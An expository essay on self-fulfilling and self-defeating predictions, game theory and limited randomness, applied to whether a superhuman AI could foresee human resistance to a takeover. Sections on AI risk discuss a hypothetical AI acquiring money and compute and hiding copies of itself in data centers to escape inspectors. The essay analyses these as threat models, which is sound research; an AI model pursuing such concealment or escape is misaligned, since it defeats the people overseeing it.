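# Predictions that change the behavior they predict, and the limit they set on an AI's foresight

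## What it means for a prediction to change what it predicts

A reflexive prediction is one that affects the outcome it is about, because people react to it or to actions based on it. Forecasts of traffic, prices, election results and bank failures can all do this. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have written about the effect for about a century, and since 2020 a branch of machine learning has also been devoted to it.

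One weekend in July 2011, the authorities in Los Angeles closed ten miles of Interstate 405, a freeway that carries more than half a million vehicles on a typical summer weekend, so that contractors could demolish half of a bridge. Officials and the press predicted gridlock across the region, which they called "Carmageddon", and the mayor promised "an absolute nightmare". Taylor and Wachs (2014), in *Carmageddon in Los Angeles*, compared that weekend's traffic counts with the average of four ordinary summer weekend days. Volumes on the 405 on either side of the closed stretch fell by more than half. Most of the likely detours also had less traffic than usual, and the drop extended more than 50 miles from the closure. Most people had cancelled their trips. The forecast was only part of the reason, since officials also pleaded with drivers to stay at home, and weekend trips are easy to skip.

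A prediction can also make itself true, as in a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictitious Last National Bank, which in 1932 is sound until a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumor hurry to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, enough withdrawals make the rumor true. Merton, a sociologist, noted that whoever started the rumor can then cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along, which is a problem for anyone who judges forecasters by results. The Los Angeles traffic forecasters had the opposite problem. Headlines afterwards asked what the big deal had been, although traffic might well have been terrible if nobody had predicted that it would be.

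### Definitions

A reflexive prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes its own outcome more likely and self-defeating if it makes that outcome less likely. These definitions are looser than Merton's. He required a self-fulfilling prophecy to begin as a false belief about the situation, and he mentioned its opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among the other names in use.

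Philosophers have also argued over how a prediction must affect the outcome to count as reflexive. On a popular definition, a prediction is reflexive if spreading it helped make it true or false. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, thinks this definition is too broad. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper stories about scientific articles will appear. Editors run stories about the prediction because the topic is fashionable, without judging whether it is correct, and their stories bring the total up to the predicted number. Harel would exclude such cases by requiring that people act because they believe the prediction. That requirement may suit the philosophy of science, but it is too strict for studying what limits a predictor, because many forecasts alter events without the people concerned ever hearing of them.

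In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished public forecasts, which the people they concern know about, from private forecasts, which those people do not know about. As *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents the distinction, private predictions have no causal power. That is true only if the forecast's owner does not act on it.

For public forecasts Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put the whole problem into one equation,

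y = R(ŷ),

where ŷ is the published forecast, y is the outcome and R is the response function, the rule that gives the outcome that follows from each possible published forecast. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that a road would fill to 80% of its capacity if nobody published anything. A published forecast of 80% scares drivers away and the road fills to 40%, while a forecast of 30% attracts them and it fills to 90%. So R(0.8) = 0.4 and R(0.3) = 0.9, and both forecasts are wrong, including the one that would have been right in private. For this road R slopes downward. For Merton's bank, if the forecast is the share of depositors who will withdraw, it slopes upward. Where R is flat the forecast is not reflexive at all, and the forecaster only has to find the one right number. Otherwise an accurate public forecast has to be a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true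 once people have reacted to it.

In practice the forecaster doesn't know R. Each occasion reveals its value only for the forecast actually published, and the forecaster has to guess the rest. This is a central difficulty in performative prediction, the machine-learning theory of models whose predictions change the data they are judged on.

R also depends on who receives the prediction. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a game with two identical roads, on which a trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers who choose that road. An even split gives everyone 60 minutes. The drivers were 50 AI agents, all running on the same small GPT model. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers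 were expected to see it and switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other road and the average rose to 95 minutes, although any single agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The predicted rush never came, and the agents were still avoiding the empty road after 100 rounds. Groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. Models from two other companies shifted in the same direction as the agents without getting stuck, and so did the original model with its reasoning mode switched on, so the lock-in is not a general property of AI systems. Still, a forecaster who had learned R from the human groups would have been badly wrong about the original agents.

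### Three things people react to

People can react to a published forecast, to actions someone takes because of a forecast, or to what they infer about the forecaster. A limit on prediction that applies when people can react in one of these ways may not apply when they cannot.

The most familiar cases are reactions to a published forecast. In an example philosophers have used since the 1950s, an agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, but the growers believe him and plant something else, so the glut never arrives. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe drivers leaving a concert who all receive the same "fastest" route and jam it. In both examples, the forecast fails because many people act on the same information at once, not because anyone wants to prove it wrong. The effect depends on how the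 forecaster distributes the information. According to *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010), drivers who all get the same report of a jam will probably over-react, whereas laboratory experiments came close to the best possible distribution of traffic by advising some drivers to leave the road and others to stay on it.

A prediction can affect people who never see it, because others act on it. If a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples with opposite effects. If a model gives a patient a high risk of readmission, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it. If a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Neither patient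 needs to know that a model exists, so keeping the forecast secret would not prevent these effects. The only way to prevent them is not to act on the forecast, which would leave it of little use to its owner.

In the lending case, customers who learn that the bank uses a scoring model may also change their payment patterns to suit it, even if they never see a score. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this harder to fix than the effect of the bank's interest rates. The bank can allow for its rates by making its predictions conditional on them, but once customers adapt to the model, the correlations it learned from past borrowers no longer hold.

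Trust also works through this channel. When Los Angeles closed the same freeway again in 2012, people knew that the first closure, a year earlier, had not been a disaster. This time traffic on the streets next to the closure rose well above normal, and by Sunday traffic across the network barely differed from an ordinary weekend, although the freeway was still shut. Taylor and Wachs attribute the change to both experience and milder warnings, but their data cannot separate the two. They caution officials that false alarms teach the public to discount the next warning.

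Some people may set out to make a forecaster look bad. Harel returns to the wheat growers and supposes that a ministry's economist now sets the price of wheat using his own supply forecasts. Growers who think the price is too low could deliberately produce less than he predicted, at some cost to themselves, so that his forecasts fail and the minister overrules him. Harel suspects that firms under price caps sometimes create shortages for this reason. He concedes that shortages have other explanations and that firms would hide such a scheme, so the idea is plausible but has no confirmed example.

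### Matching pennies

In game theory, matching pennies is a simple model of a contest between a predictor and someone who wants the prediction to fail. Two players each put down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. The first player takes both coins if the faces match, and the second player takes them if they differ. The first player is in effect predicting the second player's choice. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

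Any habit costs the second player money. If she shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who notices can show heads every time and win 60% of the rounds. She can protect herself with a mixed strategy, which picks actions at random with chosen probabilities. If she shows heads with probability ½, an opponent who shows heads with any probability q wins with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, so nothing he does improves his chances.

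When both players choose at random in this way, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies with that property is called an equilibrium, and this is the only one in matching pennies.

All this assumes that both players show their coins at the same time. Grunberg and Modigliani, whom Harel quotes, compared making a public forecast about people determined to falsify it to playing matching pennies when the forecaster must show his coin first. He then loses every round, however much he knows about his opponent. They thought this situation had little practical importance, which seems fair for most economic forecasting. Drivers and wheat growers usually want a quick trip or a good price and do not care whether the forecaster was right. Matching pennies is a model of conflict, so its lessons apply only to the extent that people want the forecast to fail.

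### How this differs from chaos

Weather is hard to predict for a different reason. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring its present state grow until, after a couple of weeks, a detailed forecast is worth very little. But a forecast does not affect the rain, just as announcing the return of Halley's comet, Merton's example, does not change its orbit. Better instruments and faster computers can therefore extend the range of weather forecasts, up to a limit, whereas better data on acreage would not have made the wheat economist's forecast accurate unless he had also worked out how growers would respond to it. Merton concluded that reflexive prediction occurs only in human affairs, but Harel shows that predictions in the natural sciences can be reflexive too. A physicist's warning of an asteroid strike could prompt an engineer to invent a way of preventing it, and predictions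 that the snow leopard would die out prompted conservation work that helped to save it. Both cases depend on agents who can respond to the prediction. Harel, writing before the road experiment, held that humans are the only such agents known, but the behavior of Ezaki and colleagues' GPT drivers now puts that in some doubt, whether or not one credits them with beliefs.

### Why the question arises over AI

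In some scenarios of AI risk, an AI system plans to take power. It is far more capable than any human, but its plan succeeds only if it foresees how people will respond, such as whether engineers will notice something odd and how quickly a government would act if they did. Critics argue that no intelligence could have that kind of foresight, because people think and adapt too.

Such a system would be very unlikely to publish its forecasts, so people would not react to them as the wheat growers did. But it would have to act, and people could respond to its actions. They could also respond to even the suspicion that it was at work, for instance by changing routines it had learned to rely on. A struggle for control resembles matching pennies more than traffic does, though it need not be strictly zero-sum, since both sides may want to avoid the most destructive outcomes. The system would have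 to be right often enough about the responses that could stop it, but not about everything, and the two camps disagree about whether that is a modest requirement or an impossible one.

There are five views on how far foresight can succeed when predictions change behavior, and some of them are compatible. The most pessimistic is that foresight defeats itself among agents who can react to it, which the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty trying to outguess each other. Game theorists reply that randomizing sets an exact limit, since no opponent can out-predict a player who mixes actions in the right proportions. Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a published forecast can still come true if there is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it, and the forecaster finds it. A fourth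 view is that publication causes the problem, so a predictor can avoid it by keeping its forecasts secret. The fifth, which draws on the financier George Soros's account of markets, is that a powerful actor can benefit from other people's reactions by promoting self-fulfilling beliefs.

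## The case that reacting agents defeat foresight

Morgenstern believed that perfect foresight was impossible wherever two people could each react to the other's plans. He first told the story of Holmes and Moriarty in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), a book in which he argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible. He told it again in *Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium* (1935), which the economist David Glasner quotes at length in Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017). Theorists who wanted to describe markets over time assumed that everyone foresaw future prices correctly, because a farmer, for example, can only make the best plan for this year's planting if she knows next year's prices. In the 1935 paper, Morgenstern argued that this assumption contradicted itself.

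### The chase to Dover

Holmes is on a train from London to Dover that makes one stop on the way. He has seen Moriarty at the station in London and knows that Moriarty will come after him. Moriarty wants to get off where Holmes does, and Holmes wants to get off where Moriarty doesn't. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait at Dover, so he gets off at the intermediate station. He is right, and he escapes.
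2. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and gone to the intermediate station.
3. Holmes would have worked that out too, and stayed on the train to Dover.
4. Moriarty would then have gone to Dover after all, which was his first plan.

Each new step reverses the previous answer, and thinking harder only adds steps. Morgenstern joked that the two men might think so long that they never acted, or that the man with the weaker mind would surrender at Victoria Station. He thought that no knowledge could end the chain, only "an arbitrary act", meaning a decision with no further reason behind it. But he also thought that a man with perfect foresight would foresee the arbitrary decision. In his view the problem was worse in a market, because it has many participants.

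The contradiction arises even without the endless chain. Suppose each man knows for certain where the other will get off, and acts on it. If they get off at the same station, Holmes has blundered, since he knew where Moriarty would be and could have avoided him; if they get off at different stations, Moriarty has blundered. One or the other must happen, so the two men cannot both have perfect foresight and both use it, however intelligent they are.

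The result is narrow, though, because one of the men can still foresee the other. Holmes does so in the first step, and a Moriarty who always thought exactly one step further than Holmes would catch him every time. The paradox requires two equally good minds, but the AI in takeover scenarios is supposed to be far better than its opponents.

Morgenstern rejected only the assumption of unlimited foresight, which he said turned ordinary market participants into "demi-gods". He accepted that people might have limited foresight, but he wanted economists to state the limits precisely, and he suspected that realistic limits would be too tight for the fully rational markets in their theories. He left open whether a market could reach equilibrium when people's foresight was faulty and uneven. His argument also depends on there being an opponent, unlike Karl Popper's later argument that nobody can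 predict their own future knowledge.

Friedrich Hayek replied in 1937. As Glasner presents it, Hayek argued that correct foresight is part of what "equilibrium" means, rather than a cause of it. If everyone's plans fit together, then everyone's expectations about everyone else are correct, and nobody needs special powers. Glasner thinks Morgenstern mistook a definition for a claim about causes.

Hayek's reply also helps show where the paradox applies. In the chase, for any pair of definite choices, one man would want to change his, so correct foresight is impossible. When drivers split evenly between Ezaki and colleagues' two roads, none has a reason to switch, so drivers who expect an even split can all be right. Morgenstern later showed with the mathematician John von Neumann that even the chase has an equilibrium if the players may randomize. But Hayek's definition doesn't explain how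 people would come to hold the right expectations.

### Whether rational players can learn to predict each other

Two people who play the same game every day might learn to predict each other by watching each other and correcting their forecasts. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games this learning fails, whatever method the players use.

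Foster and Young start with two players matching pennies for a dollar. Both players know the stakes, so both can work out the fifty-fifty equilibrium. Each correctly predicts the other's probabilities, which is all Foster and Young require of a good prediction, though neither can tell which face will come up next. Then they replace the dollar with treats. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if the faces are reversed, A buys B a bag of chips. The players meet once a day and their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes or dislikes each outcome.

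Suppose A studies the record and becomes confident that B will show tails tomorrow. A wants to match, so he will show tails. If B is a good predictor, she will foresee this and show heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. The same problem arises whenever both players settle on a definite choice, so they can both predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

A rational player, however, chooses at random only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Otherwise she always takes the better one. This condition is demanding. Suppose, for example, that B gains 1 from each treat she receives and loses 1 from each treat she buys, except that she minds buying the milk shake slightly more and loses 1.1. If she expects A to show heads with probability p, then showing heads is worth 1 − 2p to her and showing tails is worth 2.1p − 1.1. These are equal only when p = 21/41, or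 about 51.2%. She will always show heads if she forecasts 51% and always show tails if she forecasts 52%.

She can base her forecast only on her initial beliefs and the record of play. After any given number of days only finitely many records are possible, so she could have arrived at only finitely many forecasts. Her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that one of those forecasts exactly equals the number her tastes require is zero. Therefore, on any given day at least one of the players is forecasting badly.

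That version, which Foster and Young credit to earlier work by James Jordan, covers only players who think no further than today's treat. Players who plan ahead might set traps for each other or wait for complicated patterns to emerge. Foster and Young showed that planning ahead doesn't help either. Each player can flip a fair coin and come out about even, and whatever one player wins the other loses, apart from small differences in taste. So if both forecast well, neither can expect to get far ahead. But a player who leaned heavily toward heads would lose a lot to an opponent who predicted it. Good forecasting would therefore force both players to randomize for many days in a row, which again requires a coincidence of tastes that has probability zero.

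The theorem covers every two-player zero-sum game in which all the equilibria use every action some of the time, provided that small random amounts, known only to the player concerned, alter the payoffs before play begins. Foster and Young count a player as learning to predict if

(1/T) Σ |pₜ − qₜ|² → 0 as T grows,

where the sum runs over the first T days, pₜ is the player's forecast of the opponent's probabilities on day t, and qₜ is the probabilities that the opponent actually uses. This tolerates occasional bad forecasts as long as they become rare. For almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player fails even this test.

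The theorem holds for any learning rule based on the players' observed actions and for any initial beliefs, so a cleverer rule would not avoid the problem. A player has to act on a forecast to profit from it, and the opponent sees the action and may change her behavior. In *The possible and the impossible in multi-agent learning*, Young later described the result as an "uncertainty principle" for strategic interactions.

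Someone who only watches the game may predict it much better than the players can. In matching pennies, if each player responds to how often the other has shown heads so far, a rule economists call fictitious play, the long-run frequencies settle at the equilibrium, and an observer could forecast those averages. The theorem also allows one player to predict well as long as the other does not, which is the situation people fear with a superhuman AI. It assumes perfect rationality, but a player who didn't care about a difference of a hundredth of a cent could keep randomizing, and an opponent could learn her probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover a player who can read the other's private messages.

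Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their players also play each other repeatedly. Each starts with beliefs about the strategies the others might be using and updates them by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability toward the strategies that best fit what has happened so far. If those beliefs are compatible with the others' actual strategies, the players eventually predict the course of the game accurately.

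The two results differ because of that condition. Foster and Young explain that a player's initial beliefs need only contain a "grain of truth", which means giving any positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. The player can then use evidence to distinguish that strategy from the others. But if the player's initial beliefs gave it no probability, more evidence can only lead the player to the least inaccurate of the wrong strategies.

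The economist John Nachbar argued that the condition is hard to meet, and matching pennies with treats shows why. Suppose each player believes the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. On any given day, each player's estimate almost certainly makes one face look better, so each shows that face for certain. Over time, both players switch between runs of definite heads and definite tails instead of tossing a coin, so their sensible responses to their beliefs have made those beliefs false. Foster and Young's theorem implies that no choice of initial beliefs avoids this problem for more than a negligible share of possible tastes. An AI that tried to forecast human resistance might likewise fail to include what people would actually do among the possibilities it considered.

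### Versions of the argument about AI

Writers who doubt that an AI could foresee human affairs often combine Morgenstern's point with arguments about chaos and missing data. Of these three problems, better sensors would solve only the missing data.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue from chaos alone in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Better measurement extends the forecast of a chaotic system only logarithmically. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise add about ten days. They think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behavior unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they say that how far chaos affects the brain as a whole is unsolved. Such a limit would hold even if nobody knew the AI existed, because it does not depend on anyone reacting to its predictions.

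In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, writes about governments that hope AI will end surprise attacks. Much of the paper concerns data. Countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on, opponents plant false information, and past records mislead when someone does something new. In 1962 the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that there were no offensive missiles there, reasoning that the Soviets had never done such a thing before. Brenner then discusses chaos and the "butterfly effect" in weather forecasting. He comes to reflexivity only after that, in a short passage on how governments react to one another's moves.

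He concludes that social and political forecasts will remain less accurate than weather forecasts. That may be right, but feedback alone doesn't establish it, since feedback can also make behavior easier to predict. Once Merton's depositors believe that the bank will fail, they will very likely line up to withdraw their money.

Elsewhere in his essay, Brenner gives a better example of reflexivity, which he calls Handel's paradox. If an attack looks too risky for anyone to attempt, the defender doesn't prepare for it, which makes it less risky. The defender's forecast of safety is therefore self-defeating. Brenner says AI can be trained to account for the paradox but cannot eliminate it. He also expects rival governments to use AI systems against one another, so both sides in Morgenstern's chase would be machines.

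In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or winning a chess game, from long-term goals, such as running a country or seizing control of one. They accept that AI could far surpass people at short-term tasks, but they expect diminishing returns to intelligence in long-term strategy, because a forecast's error grows as it reaches further ahead, until the forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. Beyond that point, a brilliant forecaster has no advantage over a mediocre one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since made a related, testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

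Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, lower than doctors, who had scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence about AI, because boards choose chief executives for many other qualities and the comparison covers only the human range. The essay also dates from the time of GPT-3, and its remark that reinforcement learning had little success outside games is out of date.

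Most of this argument is about chaos, by which Barak and Edelman mean sensitivity to initial conditions, without all the formal requirements. They mention that the world contains many agents who are hard to predict, but they don't argue that people would become harder to predict by reacting to the AI's plans.

Another part of the essay is closer to Morgenstern's argument. Barak and Edelman point out that an AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people who had powerful short-term AI systems. They compare this to a contest between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and a company run entirely by AI. If the short-term systems kept the two sides roughly equal, neither could count on staying a step ahead. That balance would depend on people having AI systems that are both strong enough and loyal.

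Skeptics also disagree among themselves about persuasion, which would let an AI shape people's reactions as well as forecast them. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence makes persuasion much easier, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. Brenner is equally skeptical of AI as an oracle, but believes AI already changes people's political views.

### The chess engine

People who fear an AI takeover reply that winning doesn't require predicting every move. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the chess program Stockfish 17 as its example. A human opponent can easily predict that Stockfish will win, but can't predict its moves, because that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish. The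 page argues that a smarter AI would likewise be harder to predict in detail, but that it would be easier to predict that the AI would achieve its goals.

That argument is about people predicting the AI, but chess also suggests how an AI could plan without predicting people. A chess engine doesn't have to predict which move its opponent will choose. It looks for a move that leaves it in a good position against the best replies it can find, and it calculates again after the opponent moves. A takeover plan might work the same way. Money and computing power, for example, would be useful to an AI in a great many possible futures, so it could acquire them without predicting which one was coming. This weakens Barak and Edelman's argument, because an agent that can't forecast events years ahead can still prepare for several outcomes.

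The reply also requires giving up the idea of an AI that has foreseen everything, and with it any plan that works only if particular people do particular things on particular days. The AI needn't know what its opponents will do, but it must still know what they could do. In chess the rules determine the possible moves, whereas people defending themselves can invent a response that nobody had considered. The AI can adjust its plan when they do, but people might notice and react to each adjustment. The comparison also assumes that the AI is as superior in the real world as Stockfish is at chess, which Barak and Edelman dispute.

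Chess also differs from Holmes and Moriarty's situation because the players take turns and see the whole board, so a strong move remains strong even if the opponent knew it was coming. In matching pennies, the players choose without seeing each other's choice, and the weaker player can expect to break even against any engine by flipping a fair coin.

A struggle over control of an AI could include situations of both kinds. Suppose the AI has hidden a copy of itself in one of two data centers, and inspectors have time to search only one. If they choose by tossing a coin that the AI cannot observe or influence, they will find the copy half the time, however intelligent the AI is. The AI could do better by hiding a copy in each data center, so that one survives wherever they look. It would not need to predict the inspectors, but they would be certain to find a copy and learn that something was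 wrong.

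## Randomized play as the limit on out-predicting a rational opponent

An inspector who tosses a coin to choose between two data centers is guaranteed an average result that no opponent can lower. John von Neumann proved that both players have a guarantee of this kind in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. The French mathematician Émile Borel had found best strategies for some special cases in the early 1920s, but he doubted that a general result was possible, according to Siegfried's *A Beautiful Math* (2006). Von Neumann presented one in Göttingen in December 1926 and published the full proof in 1928, the same year as Morgenstern's book on economic forecasting. Morgenstern heard about it only years later, from the mathematician Eduard Čech, after giving a lecture on the paradoxes of foresight. He moved to Princeton in 1938, partly in the hope of meeting von Neumann,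 and their joint book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), includes a solution to the chase.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose that one player chooses action i with probability xᵢ, the other chooses action j with probability yⱼ, and the second player then pays the first an amount aᵢⱼ. The average payment is the sum of xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ over all pairs of actions. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that

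max over x of (min over y of Σ xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ) = min over y of (max over x of Σ xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ) = v.

On the left, the first player announces his probabilities and the second player picks the reply that hurts him most. On the right, she announces hers and he picks the reply that suits him best. The order makes no difference when the players announce only probabilities, although in matching pennies a player who must show an actual coin first loses every round. The first player can guarantee himself an average of at least v, the value of the game, and the second player can guarantee that she pays no more than v on average.

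### Holmes and Moriarty with numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern named the intermediate station Canterbury and assigned a payoff to each way the chase could end. Carter (1988) reproduces these payoffs in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. They are Moriarty's payoffs, and Holmes wants them as low as possible.

| | Holmes gets off at Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
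| Moriarty goes to Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If they meet, Moriarty kills Holmes and gets 100. If Holmes reaches Dover alone, he escapes to the Continent and Moriarty loses 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty rides on to Dover, Holmes is alive but still in England, and Moriarty gets 0.

Let Holmes go to Dover with probability p. Moriarty's average payoff is then 100p if he goes to Dover, and −50p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 150p if he goes to Canterbury. Raising p makes Dover more attractive to Moriarty and Canterbury less so. Holmes therefore limits the damage most by making the two equal:

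100p = 100 − 150p, so p = 0.4.

Either station then gives Moriarty 40. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability q, he gets 100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50 when Holmes is at Dover and 100(1 − q) when Holmes is at Canterbury. Both payoffs equal 40 when q = 0.6. So Moriarty can guarantee himself 40 and Holmes can hold him to 40, which makes the value of the game 40.

With these probabilities, the two men meet 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. Holmes reaches the Continent 16% of the time and evades Moriarty at Canterbury the other 36%.

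Holmes goes to Dover less than half the time, even though escaping there is worth more to him than escaping at Canterbury. If the two escapes were worth the same, the game would be matching pennies with a value of 50 to Moriarty, and both men would choose by tossing a fair coin. The higher payoff at Dover leads Moriarty to guard it more heavily, so Holmes does better to go there less often. Holmes still benefits from the higher payoff, because it lowers the game's value to Moriarty from 50 to 40.

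In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go by. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that each man takes the course to which their solution gave the higher probability, but that Holmes's complete victory is misleading, since he is "as good as" 48% dead when his train leaves London. Carter objects that this confuses a probability with an outcome, since nobody is 48% dead, and that Holmes would be well advised to insist on making the journey. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also take the game's positive value to mean that the odds favor Moriarty, although Holmes survives 52% of the time. The zero point of the payoff scale is arbitrary, so the sign of the value doesn't show who is more likely to win.

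### What a better predictor gains

If both men had to make definite choices, the outcome would depend on who could predict the other. Moriarty would get 100 if he knew where Holmes was going, but if Holmes knew Moriarty's choice, Moriarty could do no better than go to Dover and get 0. Holmes can remove this difference by choosing his station at random in the right proportions. Either station is then worth 40 to Moriarty on average, so however well he reasons, he does no better than if he always went to Dover.

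The limit applies to Moriarty's average payoff, not his chance of catching Holmes. Against the 0.4/0.6 mix, he catches Holmes 60% of the time if he always goes to Canterbury and 40% of the time if he always goes to Dover. The average payoffs are equal only because missing Holmes is worse for Moriarty when he goes to Canterbury than when he goes to Dover. If Holmes cared only about surviving the day, he should toss a fair coin, which would hold the risk at 50% wherever Moriarty went.

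With the 1944 payoffs, though, Holmes makes a mistake if he decides by tossing a fair coin. Moriarty can then average 50 by going to Dover, which is 10 more than the value of the game. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* works through this case and the one in which Moriarty also tosses a coin. In that second case Moriarty averages only 37.5, so Holmes's mistake hurts him only if Moriarty takes advantage of it.

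Game theorists call departing from equilibrium play to profit from such errors exploiting an opponent. A player who keeps to the safe mix can neither exploit nor be exploited, and one who departs from it to exploit an opponent usually risks being exploited in turn. If Moriarty tosses a coin, Holmes could hold him to 25 by going to Dover every time, whereas the 0.4/0.6 mix still concedes 40. But if Moriarty realizes that Holmes always goes to Dover, he gets 100.

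Holmes works out his mix from the payoffs alone, without forecasting Moriarty, so the guarantee holds despite Foster and Young's result that rational players often fail to learn each other's probabilities. If Holmes were certain that Moriarty would go to Dover exactly 60% of the time, both stations would be equally good for him and he could pick either, but he mixes in case Moriarty does something else.

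Holmes could even tell Moriarty his probabilities, as long as Moriarty didn't learn the result of the draw. If Moriarty gets a tip about where Holmes will get off, and the tip is right 80% of the time for either station, following it raises Moriarty's average payoff from 40 to 76. The difference between knowing the probabilities and knowing the result also shows what was wrong with Morgenstern's paradox, at least for this game. If foresight means knowing the other man's probabilities, both men can have it without contradiction.

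### Randomness that the predictor cannot reproduce

One chase takes very little randomness. By the standard measure, entropy (−Σ p log₂ p), Holmes's mix has about 0.97 bits and a fair coin has one. A long contest takes more, because every round needs a new draw. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that in a game of n rounds, both players need (1 − γ)n random coins to ensure that neither can gain more than γ per round by changing strategy. For example, a player with 900 coin tosses for 1,000 rounds can choose randomly in the first 900 and then has to follow a fixed rule. An opponent who knows the rule wins about half of the first 900 rounds and all of the last 100.

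Tossing a biased coin in every round to save randomness would be worse. In *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, Neyman and Okada (2000) proved how much a player with a limited supply of randomness can guarantee in any repeated two-player zero-sum game against an opponent with no such limit. Let U(γ) be the most she can guarantee in a single round with a mixed strategy whose entropy is at most γ bits. If her supply averages γ bits per round, then over a long game she can guarantee an average of (cav U)(γ) per round, where cav U is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below U. In their example, she receives 2 if the two players' choices match and 0 if they don't, so full randomness guarantees her 1 per round. With half a bit per round, a biased coin would land on its rarer side about 11% of the time and guarantee her only 0.22. If she instead tosses a fair coin in half of the rounds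 and plays predictably in the rest, she can guarantee an average of 0.5 per round.

A player with few random bits might try to stretch them by using a rule that turns ten secret bits, called a seed, into 1,000 moves. If her opponent knows the rule, he has only 1,024 possible sequences to consider. After each round, he can rule out about half of those that remain, so after about ten rounds he knows all her remaining moves.

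A much longer seed may solve this problem. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) explain in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* that this depends on whether one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient program can reverse. If they exist, a program can stretch a short seed into a long sequence that looks random to any opponent with realistic computing power. If they don't, an efficient opponent can reconstruct enough of the seed from past moves to do better than the value of the game, though possibly not by much. Most cryptography relies on one-way functions existing, but nobody has proved that they do. Greater intelligence might therefore help against a computer-generated sequence, if it led to a new way of breaking the generator, but it would not help against a fair coin that hasn't landed yet.

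Game theorists have also studied players with limited memory. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, modeled each player as a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's action, and the opponent's action then determines the next state. The player with the smaller machine can defend herself by drawing a list of n random moves and repeating it forever, which takes n states. In matching pennies there are 2ⁿ possible lists, so an opponent needs roughly that many states to memorize hers. Ben-Porath proved that, as the machines grow, the larger one's advantage vanishes unless its number of states grows exponentially with its rival's. An opponent with n² or even n¹⁰⁰ states would get only the value of the game in the limit.

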